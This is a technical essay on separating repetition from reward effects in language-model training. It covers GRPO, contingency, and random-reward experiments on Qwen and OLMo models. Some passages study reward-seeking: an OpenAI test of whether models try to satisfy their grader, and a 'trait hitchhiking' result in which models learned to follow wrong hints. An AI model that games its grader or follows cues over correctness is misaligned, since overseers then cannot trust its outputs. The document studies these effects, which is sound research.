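# Experimental controls for separating repetition effects from reward effects in training

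## Repetition, reward and contingency in neural network training

In training with rewards, a neural network produces an output, a procedure scores it, and an algorithm uses the score to adjust the network's weights (the numbers that determine how it turns input into output). These steps repeat many times. The network's behaviour may change because it learns to do more of whatever earned reward. However, training also repeats some behaviours thousands of times, and that repetition might have changed the network whatever the scores had been. Experimental controls help separate these two causes through comparison runs that keep one and remove the other. Some of these controls come from research on animal learning, where psychologists studied the same question in rats and dogs decades before anyone asked it about language models.

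### Two explanations for a verbal habit

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case in which repetition and reward were both present. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models began mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched. OpenAI traced the habit to its training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". When the company compared outputs for the same task with and without creature words, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style was higher for outputs with those words in 76.2% of the datasets.

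Reward is a good explanation but may be incomplete, because the same post also describes a loop that needs no further reward. Once the word had become more common in the model's outputs, some of those outputs went into the data for later imitation training, where a model learns to reproduce text with no score attached. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 had, and a search of its imitation data found many uses of "goblin". But GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI had found the cause, so the reward favoring these words may have affected it too. The fix does not separate the two effects either, because OpenAI both removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data.

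This hardly mattered to the company, which wanted the goblins gone, but it would matter to anyone who could make only one of the two fixes. Removing the reward should be enough if the reward mainly caused the habit, but if repetition was the main cause, the habit could persist for as long as the data contained the word.

### How an update changes a policy

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Together, these probabilities make up the model's policy and determine how likely each complete output is. A rollout is one complete output that the model samples from its policy during training. An update is one change that the training algorithm makes to the model's weights, which also changes the policy.

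Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the imitation training in the goblin case. It adjusts the weights to make supplied outputs more likely, and it treats all of them the same way.

Policy-gradient methods add a number that can differ from one output to the next. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives their common form as

Δθ ∝ Ψ · ∇θ log πθ(a | s)

Here θ is the weights, and πθ(a | s) is the probability the policy gives output a after prompt s. The gradient term is the direction to move the weights to make output a more likely, and Ψ is the score. A positive Ψ makes the output more likely, a negative Ψ makes it less likely, and a Ψ of zero has no effect.

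SFT fits the same formula. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), lists SFT as the case where the coefficient is always 1. SFT also takes its outputs from a fixed dataset, whereas GRPO samples them from the current policy. A plain comparison of an SFT model with a GRPO model therefore varies at least two things at once, the coefficient and the source of the outputs.

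In GRPO the score is an advantage, meaning a rollout's reward compared with the average reward of others. The algorithm samples a group of G rollouts for one prompt, and rollout i, with reward r_i, receives

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose a program scores four attempts at a mathematics problem, awarding 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and the rewards are (1, 0, 1, 0). Their mean is 0.5, so the differences from the mean are 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −0.5. The standard deviation is also 0.5 if the squared differences are averaged over the whole group, as in *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026). Dividing the differences by this standard deviation gives advantages of (1, −1, 1, −1). The update makes the two correct attempts more likely and the two wrong ones less likely, with equal weight on each.

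If all four attempts earn 1, each reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero and the group's rewards produce no update. The same happens if all four earn 0. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) concludes that the spread of rewards within a group drives the update, regardless of how many rollouts were wrong. The weights may still move a little, because GRPO usually includes a penalty for drifting away from a frozen copy of the model and because a batch contains other prompts. GRPO also uses clipping, which limits how far one update can change a token's probability.

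### Three meanings of repetition

To say that training "repeated" a behaviour can mean three different things, and in reward training they come apart.

Repetition can mean frequency (the number of rollouts in which a behaviour occurs), the number of updates, or the net push (the sum of the positive and negative advantages of all the rollouts that contain the behaviour). *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 outputs for each question and made a single update after each round of sampling, but its algorithm permits several updates on the same rollouts, so two runs can use identical outputs and still change the weights a different number of times.

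In the group with rewards (1, 0, 1, 0), a phrase's frequency does not determine its net push. Suppose a phrase occurs in two of the four rollouts. If these are the first and third, its net push is +2. If they are the first and second, their advantages cancel and the net push is zero. The frequency is two and the number of updates is one in both cases. A phrase that occurs in all four rollouts has the highest possible frequency but also a net push of zero, because the advantages within a group always sum to zero.

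This calculation is only approximate. An advantage applies to every token in its rollout, and two rollouts that share a phrase differ in many other ways, so opposing updates may not cancel exactly in a real network. Clipping can also prevent exact cancellation.

The distinctions between repetition, reward and contingency hardly matter in SFT, because each further pass over an output trains the model towards producing it. I suspect the everyday intuition about practice comes from this, and it transfers badly beyond SFT.

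A repetition effect is a change in behaviour that comes from how often training includes a behaviour, whatever reward that behaviour received. The effect could arise through any of the three quantities, so a control that fixes one may leave another free to vary. Frequency is also partly a product of reward. An update that favours a phrase makes it more likely, so the next round of sampling contains more of it and the model trains on it more often. Reward can also enter SFT through the selection of training data. *DeepSeekMath* describes rejection sampling fine-tuning, which samples outputs from a model, discards those with wrong answers and fine-tunes on the rest with equal weight. The scores therefore affect training only by determining which outputs are kept.

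### Contingency

Psychologists have a measure for the link between behaviour and reward. O'Callaghan, Vaghi and colleagues (2019), in *Impaired awareness of action-outcome contingency and causality during healthy ageing*, define contingency as the difference between two probabilities:

ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

The participants could press a space bar or leave it alone, and the outcome was a reward of 25 pence. If the reward arrives with probability 0.6 after a press and never without one, the contingency is +0.6. If it arrives with probability 0.6 only when the participant refrains, the contingency is −0.6, and pressing prevents the reward. When the two probabilities are equal, the contingency is zero. If both are 0.6, for example, reward follows most presses, so the learner repeatedly experiences the two together, but the reward does not depend on pressing.

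Hammond (1980), in *The effect of contingency upon the appetitive conditioning of free-operant behavior*, studied 57 rats that pressed a lever for water. Hammond set one probability of water for each second with a press and another for each second without one, to keep the reward probabilities independent of how fast a rat pressed.

ΔP describes how an experimenter has arranged rewards, but it does not always predict what a learner will do. Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, trained mice to expect water after an odour, then added water at other times, which lowered the odour's ΔP from 0.75 to 0.25. Mice that received the added water without a cue licked less in anticipation, while mice that received it after a different odour licked as before, although ΔP was 0.25 in both groups. Qian and colleagues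 also point out that ΔP ignores timing and works well only where events fall into separate trials. Language-model training often has that form, with each rollout as a trial and one score at its end, so ΔP suits it better than it suits many of the situations animals face.

For a language model, the "action" is the presence of some behaviour in a rollout. With rewards (1, 0, 1, 0), a phrase in the first and third rollouts has a contingency of 1 within the group, and a phrase in the first and second has a contingency of 0. When scores are graded rather than 0 or 1, average rewards can replace probabilities. OpenAI's comparison of outputs with and without creature words measured roughly this. It showed that a contingency existed, but not how much of the rise in goblin mentions the contingency caused.

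A little algebra connects contingency with the net push. Let k of the G rollouts in a group contain the behaviour, let D be the average reward of those rollouts minus the average reward of the others, and let σ be the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Then

net push = [k(G − k) / G] × D / σ

For the phrase in the first and third rollouts, k = 2, G = 4, D = 1 and σ = 0.5, which gives 2, as before. The first factor depends only on frequency. It is largest when half the rollouts contain the behaviour and falls to zero as the behaviour becomes universal. When every rollout contains the behaviour, D is undefined because there are no other rollouts to compare. Because frequency and contingency multiply within an update, it makes little sense to ask what percentage of the change in a finished run is due to each.

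### The causal question

A better comparison keeps the exposure and the rewards the same but removes the link between them. Exposure here means the outputs that a model trains on, including their number and order. Schulz (2026) sets out much the same requirement in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, which calls for two models whose training differs only in whether the rewards depended on their own answers. Both must receive the same rewards, so that the rewards themselves cannot explain a difference. Schulz studies how fast a model learns a later task, but the same logic applies to any behaviour one might measure.

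Neural networks are unusually well suited to separating the effects of repetition from those of reward, because two copies of a model start with identical weights, unlike two rats, which differ before the experiment begins. Any later difference between the copies comes from the manipulation or from chance in the sampled outputs and rewards. Chance alone can produce large differences, so one pair of copies is rarely enough.

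The usual comparison, between a model before and after training, measures the effects of reward and repetition together. Hunter, Koenig and Bind (2021), in *Conceptualizing experimental controls using the potential outcomes framework*, illustrate the problem with the effect of coffee on blood pressure. Comparing coffee with no drink measures the effect of everything in the cup, including the fluid. Comparing it with water removes the effect of the fluid, and comparing it with decaffeinated coffee isolates the effect of the caffeine. An untrained model corresponds to no drink. It has had no rewards that depended on its behaviour, but it has also had no updates, no practice on the training prompts and no rewards of any kind. The difference between the two models is the combined effect of all of these, and repeating the comparison only estimates that combined effect more precisely.

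Researchers at OpenAI faced a version of this problem when testing whether models seek reward. Suppose they teach a model that its grader prefers one way of writing a loop in code, and the model then writes loops that way. The model may be trying to satisfy the grader, it may have inferred that users share the preference, or the training may have made that kind of loop more salient. To address this, the researchers made the grader's preferences conflict with those of another party, such as the user, and checked which the model followed.

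The ideal comparison for contingency is hard to build when models sample their own outputs, because once two copies receive different updates, their policies differ, and soon their outputs do too. An experimenter can fix the outputs in advance and give up free sampling, or let both copies sample and accept that they will train on increasingly different outputs. Many of the differences among the available designs come from this choice.

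With random rewards, the model samples freely and the experimenter scores each rollout by chance, as in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026). On average, such rewards should favour no behaviour over another. Shuffling labels keeps a dataset's inputs and labels but breaks up their pairing. Permuted rewards are the real rewards of a run, reassigned at random among its outputs. A yoked control, a design from animal learning, receives the rewards that another learner earned, regardless of its own behaviour. Schulz also uses prewritten answers, where two copies train on the same outputs in the same order with the same number of rewards, but the rewards follow different outputs. Matched-exposure fine-tuning drops the rewards and applies SFT to the outputs that a reward-trained model trained on, or to the same number of outputs. Counting tokens and past choices requires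 no second training run. Researchers record how often each token or choice occurred and test whether that count predicts later behaviour after accounting for past rewards.

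## What the update rule predicts when rewards carry no information

The policy-gradient formula predicts that when a model trains on its own samples and the rewards carry no information about them, the average update is zero, however often the model repeats a behaviour. An experiment with random rewards can test this. But the prediction applies only to the average update, and repetition can still change a model in several ways.

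### A policy with two answers

For example, a policy might have only two possible answers to a prompt, A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. Its only weight is the logit gap, the natural logarithm of A's probability divided by B's, which is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. The answers are equally likely when the gap is zero, and A becomes more likely as the gap grows.

Training on one example of A with a score of 1 moves the gap by +0.2 times the step size, a small number that scales each update. Training on one example of B with the same score moves it by −0.8 times the step size. The size of each multiplier is the probability that the policy assigned to the other answer, so an example of the rarer answer moves the gap further. The policy samples A four times as often as B, but each A moves the gap a quarter as far, so the changes cancel on average.

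The table gives the average move per training example, in units of the step size.

| Training | Average move of the gap |
|---|---|
| Reward of 1 for every sampled answer | 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 |
| Reward of 1 or 0 by coin toss | 0.4 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0 |
| Reward of 1 for A only | 0.8 × 0.2 = +0.16 |
| Reward of 1 for B only | −0.2 × 0.8 = −0.16 |
| SFT on data with 90% A | 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.8 = +0.10 |
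| SFT on data with 80% A | 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 |
| SFT on data with 70% A | 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.8 = −0.10 |

In the SFT rows, the average move is the share of A in the data minus the probability of A under the policy. SFT therefore pulls the policy towards the frequencies in the data, and the average move is zero once the two match. This means that the number of repetitions does not determine whether a habit becomes more or less common. For example, if a model shows a habit in one output in five, training it on a dataset where one output in ten shows the habit makes the habit rarer, even if the dataset contains thousands of examples of it.

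In the goblin case, training on the imitation data could raise the word's frequency only if the word was less common in the model's output than in the data. A model's own samples match its policy on average, so training on them does not systematically raise the frequency unless someone filters them or samples them at a different temperature (a setting that controls how random the sampling is).

### Why the pushes cancel

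The cancellation does not depend on the numbers in the example. For any policy,

Σ π(a) ∇ log π(a) = Σ ∇π(a) = ∇ Σ π(a) = ∇1 = 0

where the sums run over all possible outputs. The first step holds because the gradient of a logarithm is the gradient of the quantity divided by the quantity itself. The last holds because probabilities always sum to 1, whatever the weights are. So the pushes towards all the outputs, weighted by how often the policy produces each, add up to zero. This is as true of every weight in a large network as it is of the single gap.

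With rewards, the expected update is the average of r × ∇ log π, where r is the reward. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. Since the average push is zero, only the covariance is left:

expected update = step size × Cov(r, ∇ log π)

For the two-answer policy, with p as the probability of A, this covariance is

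p(1 − p) × (average reward after A − average reward after B)

The bracketed term is the contingency of reward on answering A. The factor in front of it depends only on frequency and plays the same role as k(G − k)/G in the formula for a group's net push. If the chance of reward is 0.6 after A and 0.4 after B, the average move is 0.16 × 0.2 = 0.032. If the chance is 0.6 after both, the average move is zero.

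Adding the same amount to every reward therefore makes no difference on average, because a constant has no covariance with anything. In GRPO, equal rewards give every response an advantage of zero, so they have no effect on any individual update either. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this case in *Spurious Rewards* using Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in mathematics. When they set the probability of reward to zero, so that every response scored the same, the model did not change.

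### Traits that nobody meant to reward

A behaviour can covary with reward without anyone having intended it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive an exact expression for the change in any trait, meaning any property that one can score in an output. Let s be an output's trait score, T the average score over everything the policy produces, and ω the output's probability after an update divided by its probability before. Then

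change in T = Cov(ω, s) + average of (ω × change in s)

This is the Price equation, which evolutionary biologists use to describe how selection changes the average trait in a population. For a property of the text itself, such as whether it contains the word "goblin", the second term is zero, because a given text keeps its score when the model changes. (It can matter for traits measured inside the network.)

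Soubki and colleagues first tried this on a policy that was a table of probabilities, with 512 prompts and 16 possible outputs for each. Reward depended on a hidden quality of each output and not on the trait, but the researchers varied how strongly the trait correlated with that quality. The trait increased when the correlation was positive and decreased when it was negative, even though the reward function stayed the same.

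They then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct, not on whether it followed the hint. Models whose training hints were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in the evaluation. The example question has four options, so following a hint that is right half the time earns reward much more often than guessing.

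Hint-following spread because it was correlated with behavior that earned reward. An untargeted trait may rise for the same reason, so its rise is poor evidence for a repetition effect. Random rewards should stop this kind of spread because they break the correlation.

The Price equation alone is not enough to identify what caused a trait to change. It holds equally for SFT, for real rewards and for random rewards that happen to favor the trait, because ω reflects only the change in an output's probability. In the hint experiment, the estimated covariance closely tracked the measured change in the trait. This supports the estimation method, but attributing the change to reward would also require evidence that the rewards account for ω.

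Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, examines which training pressures make a trait more common. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for describing these pressures quantitatively. The framework is meant to give researchers a common measure, since they have mostly relied on qualitative arguments.

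### Does chance reward common answers more?

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* that even random rewards can reinforce a model's most likely responses, at least when the training prompts cover a narrow domain. The model samples those responses most often, so they also receive rewards by chance most often.

The premise is correct, since 40% of all samples from the two-answer policy with coin-toss rewards are rewarded As and only 10% are rewarded Bs, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Shao and colleagues had already rejected a version of the argument, in which random rewards help because most of the rewarded answers are correct. They replied that GRPO's advantages average zero, so if most of the rewarded responses are correct, most of the penalised ones are too. In ten typical samples from the two-answer policy,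 four As get a positive advantage and four get a negative one, and the two Bs also split evenly.

This reply is right, and the two-answer policy shows that it holds even without the penalties. Suppose the rewards are 0 or 1 and the algorithm does not subtract the average. A is then rewarded four times as often as B, but each rewarded A moves the gap only a quarter as far as each rewarded B, and in the opposite direction, so the average move is again zero. Clay and colleagues drew their rewards uniformly between 0 and 1. These rewards average 0.5 after every response, so their covariance with any push is also zero.

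The average update is thus zero if either of two conditions holds. The first is that the outputs come from the current policy and the average reward is the same for every output. The second is that the advantages average zero for every output, whether or not the outputs come from the current policy. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, prove that GRPO's advantages meet the second condition under fair coin-toss rewards, since they are distributed symmetrically around zero.

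Suppose a file of stored outputs contains 90% A, and a coin toss gives each answer a reward of 0 or 1. Training on this file moves a policy that gives A a probability of 0.8 towards A by 0.05 per example on average, which is half the effect of SFT on the same file. If the coin toss instead assigns advantages of +1 or −1, the average move is zero. Replaying stored outputs with only non-negative random scores is therefore a weak form of SFT, and any change in the model could come from the answer frequencies in the file.

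Both reasons assume that clipping does not interfere.

In Clay and colleagues' runs with OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, random rewards lowered entropy slightly when training used 100 mathematics prompts and raised it when training used 10,000 mixed ones. They attribute the narrowing to repetition of the few prompts. They may be right, but the mechanism cannot be how often common answers are rewarded by chance, because the same cancellation applies to every prompt in both sets. However, a run on 100 prompts repeats each prompt far more often, so random updates have more opportunity to accumulate on it.

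### Chance drift

Even when the average change is zero, the gap can move a lot in any one run. If a coin toss gives each sampled answer of the two-answer policy an advantage of +1 or −1, a sampled A moves the gap by 0.2 in either direction and a sampled B moves it by 0.8, in units of the step size. The average squared move is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, so the typical size of a move is the square root, 0.4.

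Because the random moves are independent, the gap's typical displacement grows with the square root of the number of samples, reaching 4 units after 100 samples and 40 after 10,000. A reward of 1 for A alone would move the gap by 0.16 units a sample, or 16 units after 100 samples and 1,600 after 10,000. (These figures assume steps so small that the policy hardly changes along the way.) A reward that depends on the action therefore soon has a larger effect than chance, but under random rewards chance is the only source of movement. With a step size of 0.01, 10,000 randomly rewarded samples would typically take the probability of A from 0.80 to about 0.86 or 0.73.

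Random rewards don't pull the policy back after it drifts. Once chance has raised the probability of A to 0.86, the policy samples A at that rate, and the average change from there is again zero. In SFT on a fixed dataset, by contrast, any departure from the data's frequencies pushes the policy back toward them. A penalty for drifting from the original model, if the training includes one, also limits drift.

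Drift of this kind should send repeated runs in different directions. Shao and colleagues saw roughly that when they removed clipping from random-reward training. Results varied widely across random seeds, with some runs improving at mathematics and others getting worse. Several runs that all move the same way are therefore much better evidence of a systematic change than one run, though they do not prove that the average push on the weights was nonzero.

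Random moves are symmetric in the weights, but researchers usually measure something else. If A has a probability of 0.8, adding 0.5 to the gap raises it to 0.868 and subtracting 0.5 lowers it to 0.708, for an average of 0.788. So equally likely steps up and down slightly lower the common answer's probability on average, whereas the argument from frequent rewards implies that it should rise. Benchmark accuracy could likewise rise or fall on average under balanced random pushes, depending on how it curves as the weights change.

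### What random updates do to entropy

Entropy is a case where someone has worked out this curvature. A standard approximation sets the change in entropy equal to minus the covariance between an output's log-probability and its advantage. Under random rewards that covariance is zero, so the approximation predicts that entropy will stay constant. Chen and colleagues calculate the next term. For rewards from a fair coin and no clipping, they find that one update changes entropy, on average, in proportion to

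−c_G × Φ(π) × η²

Here η is the step size, and c_G = (1 − 2^(1−G))/G, where G is the number of rollouts in a group. c_G is about 0.22 for groups of 4 and 0.06 for groups of 16, because a larger group averages out more of the noise. Φ depends on how unevenly the policy spreads its probability, and its sign determines whether entropy falls or rises. The omitted terms are of order η⁴ and are negligible for small steps.

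For two answers with probabilities β and 1 − β,

Φ = 1 + (1 − 2β) × ln(β / (1 − β))

Φ is positive when β lies between 0.176 and 0.824, so entropy falls on average in that range. Outside that range, Φ is negative and entropy rises. An even policy (β = 0.5) has Φ = 1. The policy at β = 0.8 is just inside the range, with Φ at about 0.17, and a policy at β = 0.9 has Φ at about −0.76.

Entropy plotted against the logit gap forms a hump that peaks at a gap of zero, where the two answers are equally likely. A half-unit step in either direction from the peak, where β = 0.5, lowers entropy from 0.693 to 0.663. Far from the peak the curve flattens, so a step towards the middle raises entropy by more than an equal step outwards lowers it. At β = 0.9, for example, entropy is 0.325, but the average after a half-unit step in or out is 0.333. The curve bends downwards between β = 0.176 and β = 0.824 and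 upwards outside that range.

Average entropy can fall across a group of runs even as the answer that was initially most probable becomes less probable on average. In the two-answer policy, after a half-unit chance step from 0.8, average entropy falls slightly, from 0.500 to 0.497, and the average probability of A also falls. Falling entropy therefore does not by itself show that the model is settling on its most probable answer.

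The entropy effect of random updates depends on η², so halving the step size and doubling the number of updates should halve it. The effect of contingency is proportional to η, so the same change should leave it about the same. Researchers could use this difference to check whether a change under random rewards comes from the curvature, if they have enough runs to average out the drift.

It is less clear how far the theorem applies to language models. It covers only one update, and the sign can change during training, since a policy at 0.8 can drift past the 0.824 threshold. Its update rule also adjusts the probability of each possible token separately, as if every context had its own entry in a table. In support of the theorem, Chen and colleagues found that entropy rose when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards and no clipping, and they link this to how unevenly the model initially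 spreads its probability. The two-answer thresholds do not apply to a model that chooses among thousands of tokens, because Φ then depends on the whole distribution.

### Behaviours that share weights

Training a tabular model on one prompt doesn't affect its outputs for other prompts, but a network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on one can affect its outputs for the others. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) gives an equation for how one output's probability changes. The equation multiplies the output's current probability by a weighted sum of the advantages of all outputs, including those for other prompts, and adds a term for the batch. The weights come from a kernel, which measures how much training on one output carries over to another.

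Sharing weights across prompts makes random drift more visible, but doesn't make it systematic. Under random rewards each advantage averages zero, and so does any weighted sum of advantages for the first update on a batch. Suppose a researcher measures how often a model writes code in its answers to 1,000 different prompts. If each prompt had its own weights, the chance movements would be independent, and the average over all the prompts would move about 30 times less than the rate for a typical single prompt. With shared weights, a chance push towards code on one prompt can raise the use of code on all of them, so the average moves too. Random rewards could therefore produce what looks like a coherent new habit, though another run might just as easily make the model write code less often.

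When the average push is not zero, as in SFT on data that differ from the policy, sharing spreads the repetition effect to behaviours that the data may not contain. megasilverfist (2026), in *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover. (imperfectly but significantly better than chance)*, describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models to show more or less of each of 24 propensities, or behavioural tendencies, and measured how the others changed. They also invited outsiders to predict the results, and the forecasts captured only part of the pattern in the spillovers. The best outside entry, called Quine, reached an average rank correlation of 0.36 with the measured changes, or 0.28 if its blank entries count as predictions of no change. Uninformed guesses would score close to zero, and the highest possible score was 0.85.

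Two datasets can contain a behaviour equally often and still change it by different amounts because of the other outputs in them. A control that holds repetition fixed by matching the behaviour's count therefore does not remove this difference. Matching the full set of outputs avoids the problem.

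## Random-reward experiments with language models

When Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, its score on a standard mathematics test rose from 49.4% to 70.8%, even though such rewards should, on average, push a policy in no particular direction. The same training with verified answers raised the score to 78.5%. Later experiments with other models and prompts produced results ranging from a large gain to a collapse.

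### The reward comparison

Every run started from the same model and used GRPO on DeepScaleR, a collection of mathematics problems. The researchers varied the rule that gave each response a reward of 0 or 1. Each batch held 64 problems with 16 responses to each, and the algorithm made eight updates per batch. The researchers left out the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, partly because it would have confounded their analysis. After 300 steps, they tested the model on MATH-500, which has 500 problems from algebra, number theory and other topics, with one attempt at each.

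| Reward | A response earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | its answer is correct | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | its answer matches the original model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Incorrect labels | its answer matches a majority answer that is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | a coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| Format | it contains a non-empty answer box | 13.8 |

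Only the coin toss removes the contingency between response and reward. One of the researchers explained in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* that it is the only rule in the comparison whose advantages do not depend on what the model writes. The format rule rewards a particular way of presenting an answer. The incorrect-label rule gives no reward for a correct answer, but it still favours some responses over others. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong labels are close to the right answer, so the rule may reward reasoning that is mostly sound. The incorrect-label run also used only problems where the majority answer was wrong, so its prompts differed from those of the other runs. Its gain of 24.1 points was therefore measured under a different contingency and on different problems, and does not show the effect of removing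 the contingency.

The gap between random and ground-truth rewards narrowed in the second half of training. At step 150, the halfway point, the model scored 78.2% with ground-truth rewards and 65.0% with random ones, which means random rewards had produced 54% of the ground-truth gain. By step 300 that share had risen to 74%, because the random run kept improving after the ground-truth run had almost stopped.

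Small differences in the table deserve little weight. With 500 problems, the choice of problems alone gives each score a standard error of about 2 points, before counting any variation between training runs. That error could explain the 2.7-point difference between random rewards and incorrect labels, but it is far too small to explain the 21.4-point gain. Interconnects reports smaller gains for most of the rewards, including 24.6 points for ground truth and 15.8 for random rewards. In its figures, the format reward did better than random rewards, with a gain of 19.8 points.

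Results were less consistent on harder tests. AIME is a demanding competition for school students, with 30 questions in each year's test set. On the 2024 questions, ground-truth rewards raised the score by 15.3 points and random rewards by 10.2. On the 2025 questions, written after the model's training data ended, ground truth had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Shao and colleagues caution that differences below about 2 points may mean nothing on so small a test. Testing only on older problems would have made contingency seem much less important than it was on new ones.

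The starting score of 49.4%, which came from the default prompt, was also low for this model, and other prompts raised it without training. Three prompts written for mathematics gave scores between 55.8% and 63.2%. A paragraph of Latin placeholder text gave the best result, 68.8%. That rise of 19.4 points was almost as large as the one from 300 steps of training with random rewards. The model could therefore already solve many of the problems it failed at the start, though I would not conclude that training and placeholder text work in the same way. In the abstract of their revised paper, Shao and colleagues wrote that large gains from random rewards on Qwen models can arise without any genuine improvement in capability.

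### Changing the probability of reward

Shao and colleagues then varied the probability of reward (0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.001 and 0). When the probability was 0, every advantage was zero, so the model did not change. It still generated responses to the same prompts and was evaluated on the same test, so its unchanged score shows that neither sampling nor testing creates a gain by itself. However, this run removed the updates along with the contingency, so we cannot use it to determine which feature of the updates mattered in the other runs.

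The other four probabilities all led to gains of 15 to 20 points. Accuracy first fluctuated with no clear trend, then rose, sooner in some runs than in others. The average advantage is zero at all of these probabilities, even those far from 50%.

The strangest run used a reward probability of 0.001. At that probability, only 1.6% of groups of 16 contain any reward, or about one group in each batch of 64. The other groups produce no update, so the runs also differed in how many groups changed the weights. But a single reward in a group produces a large advantage, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. The rewarded response gets an advantage of about 3.9, and the other 15 get about −0.26 each. When eight of the 16 responses earn a reward, the advantages are 1 and −1.

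The model's gains were similar across a 700-fold range of reward probabilities, so the amount of reward is a poor explanation for them. If the model had improved because most of its responses were rewarded, the run at 0.001 should have barely improved. The sweep kept contingency at zero and did not vary repetition in a controlled way. Repeated runs of the standard random-reward setting, with clipping on, also improved consistently, so the result does not depend on a single lucky run.

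### Other models and other checkpoints

Shao and colleagues repeated the comparison with eight more models. OLMo2-7B started at 9.0% on MATH-500 and gained 15.5 points with ground-truth rewards, but its score stayed roughly flat with spurious rewards (random rewards and incorrect labels). Llama3.1-8B-Instruct started at 36.8% and gained 7.4 and 7.2 points with informative rewards, but its score stayed flat or fell with spurious ones. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with all the other rewards, but not reliably with random ones. Large gains from random rewards were therefore mainly limited to the two Qwen models that specialise in mathematics, and the smaller of those improved more slowly.

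Three other models had already been trained with reinforcement learning, and they barely improved under almost any reward, including ground-truth rewards. A lack of improvement under random rewards is informative only if real rewards can still improve the model.

Whether OLMo gains from random rewards depends on the checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from some point in its training. Mao and colleagues took checkpoints of OLMo-2-1124-7B from pre-training on a broad body of text and from the mid-training that follows on a smaller, curated mixture. They trained each for 500 steps on newly generated arithmetic word problems. The checkpoint from late in pre-training started at 2.5% and gained an average of 79.5 points with ground-truth rewards but only 4.3 with random ones. The checkpoint from the beginning of mid-training, 5 billion tokens later, started at 13.5% and gained an average of 26.8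 points with random rewards.

Most of that average gain came from four of the eight runs, which reached between 59.0% and 77.5%. A researcher who trained this checkpoint once would have had about an even chance of seeing a large improvement. The effect also did not last through mid-training. Across 12 checkpoints, the average change under random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three. It is therefore fair to say that random rewards do not help the OLMo models that Shao and colleagues tested, but this is not true of the whole family.

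In these experiments the model sampled freely, so two checkpoints also trained on different responses. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues removed this difference by saving responses from the last pre-training checkpoint and the first mid-training checkpoint, then training both checkpoints on each set. Within a set, both received the same responses with the same random rewards, in 16 paired runs of 500 updates.

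| Source of the responses | Average gain, pre-training checkpoint | Average gain, mid-training checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training checkpoint | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| Mid-training checkpoint | 2.9 | 13.7 |

The first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because one of the mid-training checkpoint's 16 runs rose from 13.5% to 80.0% while the other 15 gained only about 0.4 points on average. The second row is stronger evidence, since the average gain without the best run is still 11.7 points.

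The same exposure therefore changed two models by very different amounts, so the effect of repetition depends on what the model could do beforehand as well as on the number of repetitions. The experiment does not test the effect of contingent reward, because neither checkpoint received it.

### Few prompts and many

If repetition drives the changes under random rewards, those changes should depend on how often each prompt recurs. Clay and colleagues compared narrow and broad sets of prompts under random rewards. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the narrow set was 100 problems from DeepScaleR and the broad set was 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. For OLMo 3, the narrow set was 100 mathematics prompts and the broad set was 10,000 prompts split evenly among mathematics, code and instruction following.

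With the narrow set, Qwen's math accuracy rose, much as Shao and colleagues had found, and entropy stayed low. With the broad set, entropy jumped at the first step and stayed high, accuracy on MATH hardly improved, and accuracy on a second set of competition problems fell.

OLMo 3 did badly with both sets. The researchers tracked its scores on GSM8K (arithmetic word problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions testing knowledge of many subjects) and IFEval (instruction following). With the broad set, entropy spiked around step 400 and all three scores collapsed. Entropy rose as much on prompts the model had never trained on as on those it had. With the narrow set, entropy fell slightly. The GSM8K score had dropped from 86% to about 32% by step 400, but MMLU slipped only from about 65% to 62% and IFEval from about 79% to 77%.

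These figures come from an SFT version of OLMo 3. On the broad set, Clay and colleagues also trained the base model and a version further tuned on human preferences. Entropy began to rise earliest in the base model and latest in the most heavily tuned one. As with the two OLMo 2 checkpoints, the effect depended on the model's earlier training.

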